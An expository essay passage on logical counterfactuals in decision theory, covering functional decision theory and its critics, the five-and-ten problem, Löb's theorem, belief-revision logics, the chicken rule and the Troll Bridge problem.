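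All this depends on having the right graph. Yudkowsky and Soares first write their theory with an operation that takes any logical sentence and gives the probabilities supposing it is true. They then say it isn't clear how to define this operation, and make the graph an input instead. Pearl showed how to find causal arrows by observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for arrows that start from mathematical facts. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

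If a function outputs "take one box", there is no possible world in which that function outputs anything else. The agent therefore needs *logical counterfactuals*, which are about what would happen if something logically or mathematically impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares considered avoiding them by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function. But the predictor modelled the function the agent really uses. For the prediction to match the choice, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating the real function as if it behaved like the other one, which is also impossible.

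### Objections to functional decision theory

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects to the theory's advice in a case with two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill anyone who takes the box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take the right box. The agent can see the bomb and knows all this. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box, because if the agent's procedure had the output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb.

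A defender can answer that agents who would go left almost never find a bomb, and so save $100. The critic replies that this agent has found one. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse, and the second of the six tests doesn't resolve it. That test requires the agent to hold fixed whatever its action doesn't affect, and the two sides disagree about whether the action affects the bomb.

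MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. It may be computing the negative of each sum, or computing the same sums in a country where the minus sign means "positive". If a predictor's symbols can be read in two ways like this, functional decision theory recommends one box on one reading and two on the other. Many predictors don't model the agent at all. One might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English both. Functional decision theory would most naturally treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two boxes, although a one-boxer would still have a better chance of finding the million.

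A different objection, from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, concerns the supposition itself. Mathematicians already suppose impossible things when they use proof by contradiction. They accept that if there were a largest prime, there would be a larger one. By that standard, everything follows from a false claim about the output of a function. If the procedure recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million.

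Alternatively, the agent could remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they refute. But then it would give probability 1 to the axioms and 0 to one of their consequences, so its opinions would not form the probability function that the formula for U(a) requires.

Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes a different output for its current decision can hold fixed what the function recommends elsewhere. If it can't, it might choose an action because of the benefits of a different choice in a different problem. He wonders why the agent doesn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". That supposition is possible, since such agents could exist, but it leaves open what else would be different if the agent were of that kind.

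### The five-and-ten problem

Logical counterfactuals also cause trouble when there is no predictor. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it ends up with. The universe is a short program that sets U equal to A.

The agent knows its own program and the universe's. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the five, although one would expect it to take the ten.

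Let Z be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose that Z has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The universe then gives the agent 5, so the first half of Z is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. The second half of Z is therefore true as well, because its antecedent is false.
4. So if Z has a proof, Z is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this, because the argument uses only the two programs.
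5. By *Löb's theorem*, a system that proves "if Z has a proof, then Z is true" also proves Z.
6. So Z does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

Löb's theorem has a short proof, though it seems to permit circular reasoning. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has a proof, then Z is true". Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can also prove that L has a proof, and combining these two proofs gives a proof of Z. By step 4, if Z has a proof, then Z is true, so Z is true. This shows that if L has a proof, then Z is true, which is equivalent to L. The system has therefore proved L, and from L it can prove Z.

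Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of Z *spurious*, although every step is valid and Z is true. The agent's mistake is to treat "if A = 10 then U = 0" as information about what taking the ten would yield. "If A = 10 then U = 10" is also true, just as the opposed conditionals about the lamps were both true when both lamps were off, but the agent acts on the first conditional.

The example depends on the agent taking the ten by default. An agent that searches for proofs about both options, shortest first, and acts on the first one it finds gets this case right, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if someone replaces the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, the spurious proof can become the shorter one.

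Adding some uncertainty often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case. If an agent is unsure what it will do only because a cosmic ray might damage its circuits, it expects that it would be malfunctioning if it took the other option, and avoids the option for that reason. Occasionally taking each action would give the agent evidence about both, but Garrabrant warns that an agent that keeps exploring will eventually try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

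### Revising by an impossible action

This agent can't use any of the standard theories of belief change to work out what the ten is worth. Suppose it takes the five and counts everything that follows from its program as a logical truth. "I take the ten" is then a contradiction. After an AGM revision by a contradiction, the agent believes every sentence, including "I get 10" and "I get 0". Update has the same result, because there is no world where the agent takes the ten, and so no closest one.

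Extensionality is another problem because it requires the agent to revise its beliefs in the same way for logically equivalent suppositions. If there were also a twenty on the table, "I take the ten" and "I take the twenty" would both be contradictions, and therefore logically equivalent. The agent would end up with the same beliefs whichever it supposed, so it could never prefer the twenty to the ten.

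*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, even before the agents suppose anything. For example, one common axiom is that an agent never believes a contradiction, which amounts to "if I believe a contradiction, it is true". If the agent believes this axiom, then by Löb's theorem it does believe a contradiction. The paper offers weaker logics that avoid this inconsistency.

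The agent could instead treat arithmetic and the facts about its program as beliefs that it can give up. "I take the ten" is then consistent in itself, though it contradicts what the agent believes. The agent now needs an entrenchment ordering to determine which beliefs to give up. It gets the right answer when "if A = 10 then U = 10" is more entrenched than "if A = 10 then U = 0", but the AGM postulates don't require that.

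### Removing beliefs before supposing

A belief base can help with the ordering. Suppose the agent's base contains the text of its program, the rule that U equals A, and the axioms of arithmetic. To suppose that it takes the ten, the agent has to drop either the program text or part of arithmetic. If it drops the program text and keeps the rest, it concludes that it would get 10. It also loses Z, which it derived from the program text, unless it has stored Z as a separate belief.

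So this repair keeps the rule for the universe and gives up the program only if the designer of the base ranks the program lowest. The agent's choice in Newcomb's problem also depends on how the base is designed. If the base describes the agent's procedure once and adds that the predictor ran the same procedure, dropping the description lets the prediction change along with the choice, and the agent takes one box. If the base describes the predictor's computation separately, the prediction stays the same and the agent takes both boxes.

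In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris_Leong objects that causal decision theory considers inconsistent situations, in which a person is the sort who defects right up to the decision and then "magically" cooperates. The main step in Chris_Leong's alternative is to erase what one knows about one's decision. One then compares the consistent situations that remain. Gallow proposed a theory of counterfactuals in 2023 on which a different choice would have broken no law of nature and changed nothing about the start of the universe. Schwarz explains why he is not convinced by it in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*.

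In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability. It no longer knows that it maximises its payoff, so it can't rule out taking either bill, and it can see that the ten is worth more. This procedure has the same form as the Levi identity, with forgetting as the contraction and supposing an action as the expansion.

It also has the same gap. Consider Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, which puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees the million, so it can infer that it will take only that box. To make the other choice possible, it has to erase something more than its decision:

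| What the agent erases | Score of taking one box | Score of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| That the million is there | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| That the predictor is never wrong | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

Chris_Leong finds it natural to erase the first and so recommends taking one box, while a causal decision theorist would erase the second. Both erasures leave consistent situations to compare, so we can't choose between them on the basis of consistency.

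An agent can also erase too much. Suppose taking one box leads to a further choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and taking both leads to a choice between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten that it maximises its payoff no longer knows how it would make the later choice, so it can't give either option a single score. Chris_Leong solves this by comparing complete policies, which cover all three choices. He presents the scheme as informal and describes the general problem as knowing which information to erase.

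### Changing the logic of supposition

One can also leave the agent's beliefs unchanged and stop impossible suppositions from implying everything. Berto (2018), in *Simple Hyperintensional Belief Revision*, argues that AGM treats inconsistent information and equivalent sentences unrealistically. People may respond differently to a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, although these are equivalent. A theory is *hyperintensional* if it can treat equivalent sentences differently.

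Berto gives each sentence a topic, which consists of the topics of its atomic sentences. After revising by p, the agent believes q if two conditions hold:

- q is true in all the most plausible worlds where p is true.
- The topic of q is part of the topic of p.

If p is impossible, it is true in no worlds, so every sentence passes the first condition. After revising by p, the agent therefore believes every sentence on the topic of p and none on any other. Suppose "I take the ten" is an impossible atomic sentence. An agent that revises by it believes both that it takes the ten and that it doesn't, but has no opinion about how much it gets. If we extend the topic by revising by "I take the ten, and either I get 10 or I don't" instead, the agent also believes both that it gets 10 and that it doesn't. Berto's agent no longer believes everything, and it can distinguish taking the ten from taking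 the twenty, but it still can't assign a value to either.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, distinguish two kinds of impossibility. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but one can suppose that it had 50, still reason with ordinary logic, and conclude, for example, that it would still be a metal. They therefore evaluate this supposition at worlds where classical logic holds. For contradictions, they add "anti-logical" worlds, where classical logic can fail. This lets them reject "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" while accepting that people would have been surprised if he had.

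An agent that takes the five could treat "I take the ten" like the sentence about gold and keep its ordinary logic. What it would get by taking the ten then depends on which worlds the model's selection function picks. Whoever builds the model chooses that function, and Huang and Wen's conditions allow it to pick worlds where the agent gets 10 or worlds where it gets nothing. If the agent treats the sentence as a contradiction instead, the result also depends on which sentences are true at the anti-logical worlds, and Huang and Wen let the builder assign these arbitrarily.

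### Supposing only what one doesn't know to be false

Yudkowsky and Soares defend logical counterfactuals by pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some conjecture were false. But mathematicians usually do this before they know whether the conjecture is true. A more recent proposal therefore treats a logical counterfactual as valid for an agent only as long as the agent doesn't explicitly know that the antecedent is false. Facts the agent could work out only with some effort don't count as explicit knowledge.

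An agent that has never tried to factorise 3871 can suppose that the number is prime and conclude that 7 doesn't divide it, without having to conclude that 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent divides 3871 by 7 and gets 553, it has to drop the supposition. Similarly, an agent that is still deliberating doesn't know what its decision procedure will output, so it can suppose each possible output in turn.

When the agent supposes an action, it keeps everything it explicitly knows, which depends on how far its computation has got. Özgün and Berto's *Dynamic Hyperintensional Belief Revision* develops a logic for agents of roughly this sort, who don't know every truth they could work out by reasoning alone. But the rule determines only when the agent may suppose an action, not what follows from it. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove Z before it has worked out that it will take the five. It may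 then still suppose that it takes the ten, and Z implies that it would get nothing. The rule also fails the first of the six tests, because it gives no answer about an action the agent already knows it won't take.

An agent can make sure that it never knows its decision in advance. Under the *chicken rule*, if it proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action at once. If its proof system is sound, no such proof exists, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false. Every action is therefore consistent with what the agent can prove, so it can suppose an action by adding it as an axiom. This is expansion, which needs no ordering. Garrabrant says that with enough time, such an agent will prove that taking the five is worth 5 and taking the ten is worth 10.

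However, the *Troll Bridge* problem shows that adding the action as an axiom can still lead to a bad decision. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses while its proof system is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will lose 10. The system is in fact consistent, so the bridge is safe.

Suppose the agent can prove "if I cross, I lose 10". It would then cross only if it had also proved that it would not cross, or that crossing was worth more than staying. If it did cross, either proof would make its system inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge and the agent would lose 10. The statement "if I cross, I lose 10" is therefore true if it can be proved. By Löb's theorem, it can be proved, so the agent never crosses.

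The *subjective theory of counterfactuals* distinguishes what an agent expects to happen if it takes an action from what it can prove about that action. The theory treats these expectations as basic opinions, much as probability theory treats an agent's initial probabilities, and constrains them only with rules that keep them coherent. The minimal rule is that if the agent accepts "if I did a, q would happen" and then does a, q must happen. An agent can obey this rule and expect 10 from crossing even if it has proved "if I cross, I lose 10". A proof that crossing is bad would then not stop the agent from crossing, so the argument above fails, and so does the proof that depends on it. The first step of the argument about the five and the ten fails in the same way.

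But the minimal rule also allows an agent to expect nothing from the ten, so that it never takes it and never learns whether it was right. One suggestion is to require the agent's expectations to match its conditional probabilities in situations that actually arise, and to let them differ only inside hypothetical arguments like the one about the troll. The argument for this is that otherwise the agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss. The suggestion doesn't include a worked-out rule, and causal decision theorists would reject the requirement because it favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

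Experience may not resolve that disagreement. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a perfect predictor, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. In one round it takes only the second box and gets $10. On a causal view, it would have got $11 by taking both, and on a view like Yudkowsky and Soares's, it would have got $1. In the next round it takes both boxes and gets $1. On the causal view, it would have got nothing by taking one box, and on the other view, it would have got $10. The agent sees only the result of the choice it made, and the two views agree about that result. By contrast, an agent that was wrong about the wiring of the lamps could find out by pressing B's switch.
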